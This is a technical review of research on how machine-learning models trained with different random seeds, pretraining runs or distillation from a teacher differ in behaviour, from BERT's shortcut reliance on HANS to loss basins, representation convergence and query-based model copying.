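HANS contains pairs that are easy for anyone who follows the grammar and hard for a model that relies on shared words. One pair reads:

- The doctor visited the lawyer.
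- The lawyer visited the doctor.

"The doctor saw the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer saw the doctor." A model can do well on much of the ordinary data by assuming that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all of the other's words, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer here. Across pairs like this one, with the subject and object swapped, one copy of the model got none right and another got 66% right.

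This shortcut also fails on four other types of pair in HANS. The table gives an example pair and the 100 copies' scores for each type.

| Type | First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The nurse near the pilot thanked the singers. | The singers thanked the pilot. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
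| Relative clause | The pilots called the nurse who the singers thanked. | The nurse called the singers. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The nurses thanked the pilots and the singers. | The pilots thanked the singers. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The pilot was thanked by the nurse. | The pilot thanked the nurse. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

This spread is too large to be due to chance. On the swapped sentences, the average score was 19% and the standard deviation was 17 percentage points. Independent errors could produce that much variation only if the test had about five sentence pairs, and HANS has far more of each type.

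The copies differed in how much they relied on the shortcut. Their scores over the five types in the table together ranged from 5% to 55%, and the higher-scoring copies did not simply answer "no" more often. On pairs where the second sentence uses only words from the first and does follow from it, every copy scored between 93% and 98%.

But none of the copies had fully learned the grammar. HANS merges "contradicts" and "neither" into one answer, so guessing would score 50%. The best copy scored only modestly higher than that on swapped sentences, and every copy failed almost completely on passives. McCoy and colleagues also tested two related shortcuts. One is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words inside it. The copies scored between 1% and 14% where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, as in "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not imply "The actor danced".

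The copies showed almost no spread on passives because they all relied on the shortcut, so a developer who had tested only passives might have wrongly concluded that the seed made no difference. Results varied on the swapped sentences because some copies relied on the shortcut less consistently.

Even on the ordinary data, the shortcut was slightly less accurate than using grammar. Some of the 526 pairs that every copy got wrong contain sentences that share nearly all their words, although the first does not imply the second. A model that classified these pairs correctly would have a slightly lower held-out error. Such pairs are probably too rare for training to reliably prevent the model from learning the shortcut, and their effect on a score would be hard to distinguish from the differences of about a point between runs.

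### Varying the pretraining, or only the data order

All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining would make them vary more. Sellam and colleagues tested this by pretraining BERT 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuning each model five times on a range of tasks. One pretraining run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, which helps explain why most researchers vary only the fine-tuning.

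| Test data | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS pairs on which the shortcuts fail | 88.3% | 81.9% |

A new pretraining seed raises disagreement from 6.4% to 9.9% on ordinary pairs and from 11.7% to 18.1% on hard ones. Sellam and colleagues stress that the difference is larger on the hard pairs, at 6.4 percentage points compared with 3.5, but the relative increase is about 55% in both cases. The hard pairs already produce more disagreement, and changing the pretraining seed increases it by about the same proportion on both kinds of pair, so these figures are not evidence that pretraining matters especially for shifted inputs.

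Agreement on the hard pairs also looks high partly because the copies get many of the same pairs wrong. Accuracy on these pairs is more informative, as it varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed. A study that repeats only the fine-tuning would miss that variation.

Sellam and colleagues found systematic differences between pretraining seeds in another stress test, for gender bias. They trained models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and scored how closely the models' choices followed gender stereotypes about occupations. The scores, averaged over five runs for each pretraining seed, were 0.45 ± 0.11 across seeds. If the pretraining seed had made no difference, the spread would have been about 0.05.

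They then took five pretraining seeds and trained 25 more pronoun models from each. One seed differed from the other four, averaging 0.57 compared with 0.37 for the seed they chose as a baseline (p = 0.009). Because they singled out that seed after seeing it was unusual, the p-value overstates the evidence for this particular pair, but this selection doesn't affect the wider spread across all 25 seeds.

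Data order alone may be enough to make training runs behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to classify the two objects in a picture as identical or different. The networks started from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Because the starting weights were fixed, the random seed affected only how the training pictures were grouped and ordered.

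In one set of five runs, the researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer on pairs of black squiggles. Its median accuracy on new squiggles was 99.6%. They then tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. Most of the runs were almost always right on all three, but one did much worse on each. Runs of a ResNet, an older kind of image network, also differed in accuracy after fine-tuning on handwritten characters. Most scored above 80% on the other kinds of object, but two of the five did substantially worse.

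The same runs did worse on every unfamiliar kind of object, which suggests a systematic difference. The frequency of such runs is much less certain, because one bad run in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Of the eight combinations of CLIP network and training set, Tartaglini and colleagues saw a split on all three tests only in these two, which also generalised best.

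### Image models that hardly differ

Other image models vary little on the same kind of test. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks on collections that contain several styles of picture, keeping one style out of training. For example, a network might learn to recognise dogs and houses in photographs, cartoons and sketches, and then be tested on paintings. They repeated experiments with three seeds and reported that the choice of seed had a negligible effect on the results.

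The choice of pretrained network mattered far more. On one collection of household and office objects, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar style, while the best larger model scored 87.4%. When accuracy on familiar styles was high enough, it also predicted accuracy on the unfamiliar one well. A developer who picked the settings with the best ordinary validation score would have come close to the best available choice.

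This is evidence that held-out accuracy helps predict performance on shifted inputs. It bears less directly on tied models, which a developer cannot separate by held-out error. The 100 networks ranged from about 3 million to over 600 million parameters and differed widely in quality, and a strong correlation over such a range can coexist with no correlation among models within half a point of each other.

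Three seeds are also a small sample. If one run in five ended up in a worse group, as with the squiggles, there would be about a 51% chance that none of the three runs did (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Repeating the test on many networks would make such a split easier to detect, unless it occurs in only a few of them. All three runs also started from the same pretrained weights, so the comparison leaves out any variation from pretraining.

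Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet networks from scratch, enough to avoid the problem of a small sample. Their accuracy varied several times as much on sketches as on ordinary photographs, but the standard deviation on sketches was still only about a quarter of a percentage point, which a developer would rarely care about.

Naganuma and colleagues also found cases where ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on the unfamiliar styles. Newer training recipes had raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by up to about five points, but after fine-tuning, networks trained with some of these recipes often did worse on those styles than the original versions. EfficientNets, whose design came from an automated search for high validation accuracy, also did worse than their ImageNet scores would suggest. These are differences between training procedures, so repeating one procedure with new seeds would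 not have revealed them.

### What separates the cases

A wide spread seems to require rival rules that fit the training data about equally well, test inputs on which those rules give different answers, and a training method that does not consistently favour one rule. The studies above are consistent with this account, though none of them set out to test it as a whole.

Much of the gap between the BERT and image results comes from the kind of test used. HANS isolates sentences on which a shortcut fails. A test on a new style of picture includes many easy images and perhaps a few on which rival rules conflict, so the average hides the conflict. If swapped sentences made up 1% of a larger test and the copies of BERT did equally well on the rest, the spread of 66 percentage points would shrink to less than 0.7 points, and a developer would call the effect of the seed negligible.

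The image models may therefore differ in ways nobody has isolated, or they may have learned much the same thing. Accuracy on a whole style of picture cannot show which is true. A developer could find out by grouping the pictures according to which shortcut would fail on them, such as putting animals against unusual backgrounds in one group, and comparing the runs on each group.

Equally accurate models may behave alike on shifted inputs even when several rules fit the training data. Tartaglini and colleagues trained some networks on coloured, textured shapes. Identical objects matched in colour, texture and outline, and different objects differed in all three, so a rule based on any one of these features would fit every training picture. They then showed the networks objects that matched in only some of these features.

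The CLIP transformers mostly relied on colour and texture together. They typically called two objects the same in 89% of cases when colour and texture matched but outline did not, and in 9% when texture and outline matched but colour did not. Their median accuracy was 100% on new coloured shapes and 50%, or chance level, on black squiggles. Training kept favouring the same features, so these runs did not split into good and bad groups, even though the data left the choice of rule completely open.

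With squiggles, which had no colour to use as a cue, the transformer runs did generalise differently. But cues other than outline were also available. Tartaglini and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image features without changing CLIP. It reached 82% on new squiggles but only 51% to 56% on the other objects, so the features must contain a cue that works for squiggles and little else. The run that failed to generalise may have relied on such a cue, although the researchers did not test this.

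A network's design affects how consistently it learns the same rule when it is retrained. McCoy and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained six types of network 100 times each on artificial sentences that two grammatical rules explained equally well. Some types adopted the same rule in run after run. Other types leaned strongly toward one rule in some runs and toward the second in other runs, although the training data were the same.

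McCoy and colleagues draw two possible remedies from their results, which are to use a model with stronger built-in biases or to add training examples that distinguish the rules. Stronger biases make runs more alike but help only if they favour the right rule, as the networks that relied on colour show. Adding examples works whichever rule the model would otherwise have learned, but the developer has to know which rules to distinguish. For an imitator, the extra examples would be the target's answers on inputs where a shortcut and the intended rule lead to different outputs.

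### Robustness across seeds, and larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small and old by current standards. The 2026 study *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* examines the same question for a property that ordinary accuracy does not measure, the share of images on which software can prove that a network resists small changes to the image.

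The study trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and another ten to detect frost in images of Mars's surface. It then checked each network on 100 test images, at several limits on how much each pixel could change.

| Task | Standard deviation of accuracy | Largest standard deviation of certified share | Correlation between two halves of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.057 points | 28.9 points | 0.97 to 0.99 |
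| Frost on Mars | 0.198 points | 11.8 points | 0.31 to 0.83 |

With 100 images, chance alone can produce a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 5 points. The digit networks' standard deviation is many times larger, and the networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other, so their differences appear both large and systematic. The evidence is weaker for the Mars networks. At five of the six limits, their standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, close to what chance could produce. At four of the six, the correlation between halves was too low to be significant with ten networks.

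Two features of the design affect how to interpret the digit result. Training stopped as soon as a network passed a set accuracy on the test images, 99.4% for digits and 84% for Mars. This made the networks nearly equal in accuracy, as the comparison requires, but some may have trained longer than others, which could have changed their robustness. An image also counts as certified only if the software completes a proof within five minutes, so a network that is harder to analyse may have fewer certified images even if it is no easier to fool.

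The study compares the spread among its 20 networks with the improvements in certified robustness reported by 11 other papers, the largest of which was 9.85 points. None of those papers gave a confidence interval. The comparison is a good reason to be cautious about results from single training runs, but many of the papers propose ways to train networks for robustness, while the study's networks were trained with an ordinary loss that rewards only correct answers. When the loss also rewards robustness, training constrains it directly, so networks trained from different seeds may differ much less.

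Some of the splits may disappear in larger models. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the cluster of runs that failed a multiple-choice exam disappeared when the model was three times as large. Naganuma and colleagues also found that pretrained networks did better on unfamiliar styles of picture when they were larger or had been pretrained on more data.

Better accuracy on the shifted inputs also limits how much equally accurate models can disagree there, since their disagreement cannot exceed twice their error rate. In the study by Naganuma and colleagues, the best network scored 96.7% on the unfamiliar style in one collection, so two networks with that score could disagree on at most 6.6% of the pictures. On a harder collection with 345 kinds of object, the best score was 77.8%, so two networks with that score could disagree on up to 44%.

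## Whether repeated training settles on one solution

Even when many solutions fit the same data, training may reliably find only one kind. The CLIP transformers relied on colour and texture in run after run, whereas the fine-tuned copies of BERT differed in how much they relied on shared words. A developer who has trained one imitator needs to know which case applies before treating that model as typical of what the same procedure would produce.

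Path dependence is the sensitivity of a final model's behaviour to the details of its training. When it is high, a small change such as a new data order can alter how the finished model handles unfamiliar inputs. Features learned early tend to survive and shape what the model learns next, so a check halfway through training is good evidence about the end result. When path dependence is low, different training runs produce models that behave alike. Later training may erase features learned early, so a property seen halfway may vanish. But a developer can then predict the outcome from the training method's general tendencies, such as a tendency to find simple functions, without following training step by step.

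### Random variation and deliberate changes

Training with new seeds tests for only one kind of path dependence. If all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same kind of solution, nobody would find the exception by trying seeds. Yet picking out one outcome in 10¹⁵ takes only about 50 yes-or-no choices (2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵), and a simple change to the training can be that selective. In a small network trained on toy data, penalizing large weights for only the first 100 steps led to a different boundary between the classes, which persisted for at least 5,000 steps.

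Ordinary runs of such a procedure all end alike, so one could fairly say that it hardly depends on its path in practice. That is reassuring for a developer who reruns the same code, because the variation between seeds is what matters in that case. But if two organisations train models to imitate the same target using different penalties or learning-rate schedules, their models may differ more than the variation between seeds would suggest.

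### Separate basins

Researchers often picture each setting of a network's weights as a location and its loss as the height there. A basin is a low region in which the straight line between any two points stays low. For two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the barrier between them is

max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ],

which is how far the loss along the line rises above a weighted average of the losses at its ends.

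Altıntaş and colleagues used barriers to find out when a network's course becomes fixed. They trained a small image network on CIFAR-10, copied it at a chosen step, slightly altered the copy's weights, and then trained both on the same batches. Alterations that caused high barriers when made at the start of training caused much lower ones when made just 0.5% of the way through, and by the halfway point only very large alterations caused any barrier. Reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's did not lower the barriers, so the networks probably differed in more than the order of their units. Wider, shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at first, but combining both changes did not remove the initial sensitivity.

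Pretrained networks are usually far more stable when fine-tuned, but language models are a partial exception. Altıntaş and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers.

Two networks separated by a barrier may still behave alike, but *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) linked barriers to differences in behaviour among the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had tested on HANS. The researchers compared the five copies that did best on pairs where relying on shared words fails with the five that did worst. Loss on ordinary sentence pairs mostly stayed low along lines between copies in the same group, while lines between the two groups crossed a barrier. The researchers then sorted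 the copies into two clusters using only such barriers, and a copy's cluster predicted its HANS score well. They found similar clusters on two other tasks, spotting duplicate questions and judging whether sentences are grammatical. Earlier work on image classifiers had generally found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share one basin.

Copies in the larger basin were more sensitive to grammar, but they tended to predict that a sentence implies any clause or phrase inside it. Copies in the smaller basin treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words, and often did better on cases where that prediction about clauses is wrong. A developer who chose the basin with the better score on swapped subjects and objects would therefore get a model more prone to errors about clauses.

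Longer training did not generally bring the clusters together. On the duplicate-question task, some copies near the boundary drifted toward the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly separated. Juneja and colleagues conclude that a developer could detect early in training which shortcut the finished model will use. This is the clearest evidence for high path dependence in fine-tuning, although ordinary accuracy also differed between the clusters, so held-out error gave some indication of the split.

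Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the copies diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on swapped sentences, fed the output of one copy's early layers into another's later layers, and measured accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs. Joining two copies at an early layer barely lowered accuracy. Past about three quarters of the way up, joining a good copy to a bad one clearly lowered accuracy, while joining two good or two bad copies still had little effect.

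The test needs no unusual inputs, so it could help when nobody has thought of the right stress test. But Brown and colleagues already knew which copies belonged together and did not try to identify the groups from the joins. All the copies also got their early layers from the same pretrained model, so it isn't surprising that those layers remained interchangeable.

### Which random choices matter

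Accuracy varies more in some of the pools of 100 networks that Apicella and colleagues trained than in others. This helps explain why new starting weights gave smaller Rashomon sets on tabular data, though those sets had more conflict. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, for runs that processed 32 examples at a time.

| What varied | Spoken letters | Handwritten digits | Waveforms | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
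|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Data order | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dropout | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| All three | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A wide spread leaves fewer networks close to the best one in the pool. On the three tabular datasets, near-best networks with different starting weights also tended to rely on different input features. When all three sources varied, as they do in normal training, the results were close to those from varying only the starting weights.

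On the two image datasets, the choice of source made much less difference. The images or the network could explain this, since Apicella and colleagues used different architectures for tables and images. The comparison is also limited because every network in the data-order and dropout pools began from the same starting weights, so those pools contain only solutions reached from one starting point. Imitators fine-tuned from one pretrained model have the same limitation, and their agreement may not extend to imitators built on a different one.

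### Whether larger models converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues make the boldest case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). A representation is the list of numbers a network computes from an input on the way to its output. They report that as image models and language models grow, the representations in the two kinds of model become more alike in which inputs are close together and which are far apart. They propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they name after Plato's ideal forms.

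Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent trend comes from how researchers measure similarity. Many common scores are above zero even for two unrelated sets of representations, and this baseline grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of values in each representation and n is the number of inputs. Larger models have wider representations, so they look more alike if n stays fixed. Depth also raises scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gets higher by chance as the number of comparisons grows. Two 12-layer models require 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models require 2,304.

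To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled which representation belonged to which input and recorded the similarity scores that arose with no real relationship. After this correction, the growth of overall similarity with model size largely disappeared, but the overlap in nearest neighbours remained. Among 1,001 inputs, two models would share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours by chance, and these models shared significantly more. The distances to those neighbours matched less closely.

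Two later papers dispute how to interpret these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the neighbour scores and the overall scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them may not necessarily reflect a difference between local and global structure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation, and that calling it a shared picture of reality requires explaining what makes a representation represent one thing rather than another.

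Models from repeated training runs still agree about which inputs resemble each other, but they can give conflicting answers. For example, two models can both place a borderline photograph near the same neighbours while one labels it "cat" and the other "dog".

A more direct reason to expect the outputs of better models to converge is that they are all approaching the same right answers. In the medical-imaging study by Lockfisch and colleagues, larger networks agreed noticeably more only where they were also more accurate. The argument can be made exact for language models, which give a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and its own. If that excess is K nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability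 the model gives to any set of tokens is off by at most √(K/2) on average. Two models each within 0.02 nats of the minimum therefore give probabilities that are, on average, within 0.1 of the true ones and within 0.2 of each other.

Like the earlier bound for labels, this one holds only on the training distribution. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human text, but a developer can estimate K directly if the target is a model whose probabilities are available.

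Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much language models trained with different random seeds differ. They took five seeds at each of five sizes from the models that van der Wal and colleagues had released, and computed the divergence between seeds on 4,662 tokens of held-out text at many points in training.

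Agreement between models trained from different seeds rose and fell during training. For about the first 16 steps, every model gave almost equal probabilities to all tokens. By step 256, the models had learned how common each token is, and they agreed closely. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and moved sharply apart, even though each kept getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly came together again, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they were at the start.

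The models also converged more on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" and "of" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On infrequent tokens, their predictions ended further apart than they had been before training. A model trained to imitate a person could therefore have a low average loss while its predictions for the words that carry most of the meaning still depended on the seed. The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters. The trend with size suggests that larger models would agree more, but the experiment cannot show whether they would ever agree as well on rare words as on common ones.

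### Repeated pretraining of language models

Repeated pretraining reproduces average scores and the broad course of learning more reliably than individual answers. In the 50 runs by van der Wal and colleagues, agreement on multiple-choice answers rose to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to its final level of about 0.5 by about step 10,000. They suspect that agreement peaked early because all the models at first chose the same wrong default answer. Over the same period, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal representations became better at recovering linguistic information such as parts of speech, at much the same time in every seed.

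The two outlier runs can be used to test whether early checks work. Van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics of each saved model's weights and fitted a model with five hidden states to the sequence of these statistics. Stable runs passed through the states in order. Both outliers entered one of the states too early, skipped the state that usually follows it, and later returned to an earlier state. These departures began well before their test scores dropped. But the researchers could not reliably predict a run's final performance until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, when stopping a run would save little computation.

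Two newer experiments also found stable averages. *ReScraper* (2026) pretrained a model with 400 million parameters five times on each of two versions of a web corpus. The mean benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of just under 0.004, and the worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters three times, varying both the starting weights and the data order, and obtained average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Training first on artificial strings of brackets added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

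A similar experiment gave much less stable results. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) also trained models on artificial languages first, with three runs of each set-up. It found unexpectedly high variance between runs of the same set-up, both in its smallest models (154 million parameters) and in its larger ones. For some combinations of artificial and natural language, training on the artificial language first helped in some runs and hurt in others. Part of the contrast may be due to this experiment's measure, token efficiency, which is how much text a model needs to reach a given loss. Late in training the loss falls very slowly, so a tiny difference in loss between two runs can correspond to a large difference in the amount of text.

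Some temporary failures recur in every run but differ in severity. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a stage in training when small language models do worse than chance on sentences that repeat a name. All nine runs went through this stage: three with new seeds, three with new data orders and three with new starting weights. Accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7%, but it ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% among the runs with new seeds or data orders. Replacing the repeated name with a different one the second time it appeared reduced the error in every run, so the cause was probably the same each time.

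Internal organisation follows a similar pattern. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how a model's attention heads respond to different kinds of token, and reported an "astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale layout across four seeds. The details differed, but the paper did not trace why because it studied only one seed closely.

Across repeated training runs, style can be much more consistent than accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The seed affected accuracy more than any change to the data or training recipe that the project tested. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, at an average length of between 132 and 152 words. Judging imitators by whether they sound like the target could therefore miss large differences in accuracy. The model was a mixture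 of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and the paper does not establish whether this made the results more sensitive to the seed.

### Similar outputs with different internals

Two models that give nearly the same outputs don't necessarily work in nearly the same way. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this for a broad family that includes most language models and classifiers. In this family, the last layer turns an input x into a vector f(x), each label or token y has its own vector g(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)).

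If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then a single linear transformation (such as a rotation or a stretch) turns one model's vectors into the other's. A linear classifier can therefore read the same information from either model.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have nearly equal output distributions, with an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, even when no linear transformation brings their representations close. They start with a model whose inputs form clusters, one per label, and build a second with the clusters arranged differently. They then lengthen the label vectors in both, which makes the models more confident. In their simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the similarity of the representations, on a scale from 0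 to 1, never rose above 0.001.

The divergence stays small despite the rearrangement because it gives little weight to unlikely labels. Suppose one model gives a photograph a 0.999 probability of being a cat, 0.0009 of being a dog and 0.0001 of being a truck, and a second model swaps the last two figures. The divergence is 0.0009 · ln 9 − 0.0001 · ln 9, or about 0.0018 nats, which most developers would ignore. But the first model gives "dog" nine times the probability of "truck", and the second does the opposite. On an unfamiliar photograph, where "cat" is not the obvious answer, that difference could determine which label each model chooses.

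A stricter measure of closeness restores the guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove that two models have similar representations if the average difference between their logits is small enough. Logits are the scores f(x) · g(y) from which a model computes its probabilities. In the example, the logits for "dog" and "truck" each differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, so the swap is obvious. If no probability is ever below τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million and the bound is useless in practice.

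Evidence that ordinary training produces such pairs is weaker than the proof. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two numbers in the final representation so that they could plot it. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their outputs were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1 nats. The pair shows that models with similar performance can have different internals, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's.

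The same researchers trained networks of several widths to classify points on a plane, using 20 seeds at each width. The wider networks had more similar outputs, by the researchers' own stricter measure, and more similar representations. But the task was tiny and the theory covers only the final layer, so neither result establishes how similar two large language models are in their earlier layers, where most of the computation happens.

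## Whether learning from a teacher's outputs fixes the student's behaviour

Imitating a teacher has two advantages over learning from a fixed set of labels. The teacher can label any input the developer sends it, and if the teacher is a model, it can also return a probability for every possible answer. With enough of these outputs, the student might have little room to behave differently from its teacher.

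### What soft labels add

Suppose a teacher sorts handwritten digits into 7s, 1s and 4s, and gives one image probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The hard label is just "7", so any student that ranks 7 first matches it. The soft label is all three probabilities, which also show that this 7 looks more like a 1 than a 4. A student that gave 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09 would match the hard label but not the soft one.

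Soft labels completely determine a simple student model in which the logarithm of the ratio between any two class probabilities is a linear function of d input features. With three classes, two such log-ratios define the model, and each has d weights and a constant, so there are 2(d + 1) unknowns. Each soft label gives two equations, so d + 1 suitably varied inputs are enough to solve for all the unknowns. Hard labels give only inequalities, such as "7 is more likely than 1", and a range of weights satisfies any finite number of these.

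Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, use the standard loss for training on soft labels:

loss = −τ² · Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ.

Here pⱼ and qⱼ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class j after dividing all their logits by a temperature τ. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. At τ = 4, the teacher's 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. Swapping the two lower probabilities in the student's output then adds about 1.1 nats to its loss, compared with 0.18 at τ = 1. A higher temperature therefore gives more weight to unlikely classes, which have almost no effect on the ordinary divergence.

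### Students that could have matched their teachers

Stanton and colleagues gave many of their students the same architecture as the teacher, so an exact copy was possible. In a small experiment, distillation nearly produced one. They trained a teacher on 200 handwritten digits, then trained a student on the teacher's outputs for up to about 760,000 images of digits and letters. With enough images, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of test digits.

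A larger network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, matched its teacher much less closely. Agreement on test photographs stayed below 80%, even when the researchers added synthetic images to the distillation data. The extra images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. With a small distillation set, the student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only when the student doesn't copy the teacher exactly.

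Part of the remaining agreement came from accuracy alone. Two models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each teacher with students of another, independently trained teacher. Those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

Low agreement has two possible causes. The distillation data may be insufficient, so that several students fit the teacher's outputs equally well but differ on other inputs. Or the optimisation may fail, so that the student does not fit even the outputs it trained on. To test the first explanation, Stanton and colleagues altered the images in many ways, and also trained students on photographs outside the teacher's training data. Agreement with teachers made of several networks never rose above about 86%. Ordinary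 crops and flips with a temperature of 4 already gave 84.5%, so a shortage of data could not be the main obstacle.

The evidence better supported the second explanation, that training fails to find a student that matches the teacher. When the distillation set included 50,000 synthetic images, a student with the teacher's own architecture matched the teacher on only 95% of that set. With a heavy mixture of rotations, flips and colour changes, the match fell to about 60%, yet the student agreed with the teacher on test data more often than it did with some milder alterations. More varied data ruled out more students that differed from the teacher, but it also made it harder for training to find one that matched.

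In a simpler experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on 79% of training images after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000, although the teacher's own weights would have scored 100%. Agreement reached almost 100% when the student started from a blend of 37.5% of the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random weights. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights, the student ended in a separate basin with a higher loss.

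A student that contradicts its teacher on a fifth of the training images fits those images far worse than an exact copy would, so it is not an example of predictive multiplicity. A developer can also detect the problem by checking agreement on the training data. These 2021 results are evidence that distillation can fail to produce a good fit. They do not show how much two students would differ if both fitted the teacher well.

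### Accuracy and agreement in language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied Qwen and LLaMA students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation helped the smallest students most and often raised students' agreement with the teacher. On one set of arithmetic problems, a small Qwen student gave the same final answer as its 14-billion-parameter teacher 84.7% of the time, compared with 73.7% for a version fine-tuned without the teacher.

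But students' performance had little connection with how often they agreed with their teachers. None of the correlations across eight commonsense tests was statistically significant. Across six mathematics tests, all the correlations were negative, and two were significant.

"Performance" here seems to mean the improvement from distillation, since Ramesh and colleagues also report that it falls as students get larger, even though larger students are more accurate. Accuracy itself must be related to agreement when both models are nearly always right. On the same arithmetic problems, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 97.2% and its teacher 96.2%, so they must have agreed on at least 93% of them. The finding still means that a large gain from distillation is poor evidence that the student has become a close copy of its teacher.

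A student can also give the same final answer as its teacher but reason differently. Ramesh and colleagues describe one student that reached the right answer through entirely different steps from its teacher's, and another that followed the teacher's steps closely but calculated 28 × 4 as 56.

### Copies made through queries

Someone who copies a commercial model through queries usually has neither its weights nor its training data. Baltz and colleagues simulated this with US census records on three tasks: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, has a job, or lives in the same home as the year before. For each task, they trained one target model, queried it on a fifth of the data, and trained a copy with the same architecture. With one copying method, Knockoff Nets, fidelity stayed above 0.91 on all three tasks.

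Baltz and colleagues then looked for near-equivalent copies by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of a copy's units, making 5,000 variants at each rate. Ambiguity, the share of people who received a conflicting prediction from at least one variant, ranged from 20% to 100% across the tasks and both copying methods.

This is weaker evidence against faithful copying than it may seem, because ambiguity cannot fall as variants are added. On the task about moving home, ambiguity reached 100% with at most 3% of units switched off, but discrepancy stayed near zero, so no single variant differed much from the copy.

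At the same low dropout rates, discrepancy was 8% to 10% for income and about 4% to 5% for employment. In a separate test on chest X-rays, copies with a fidelity of about 0.96 had ambiguity of 30% to 74% but discrepancy below 4.4%.

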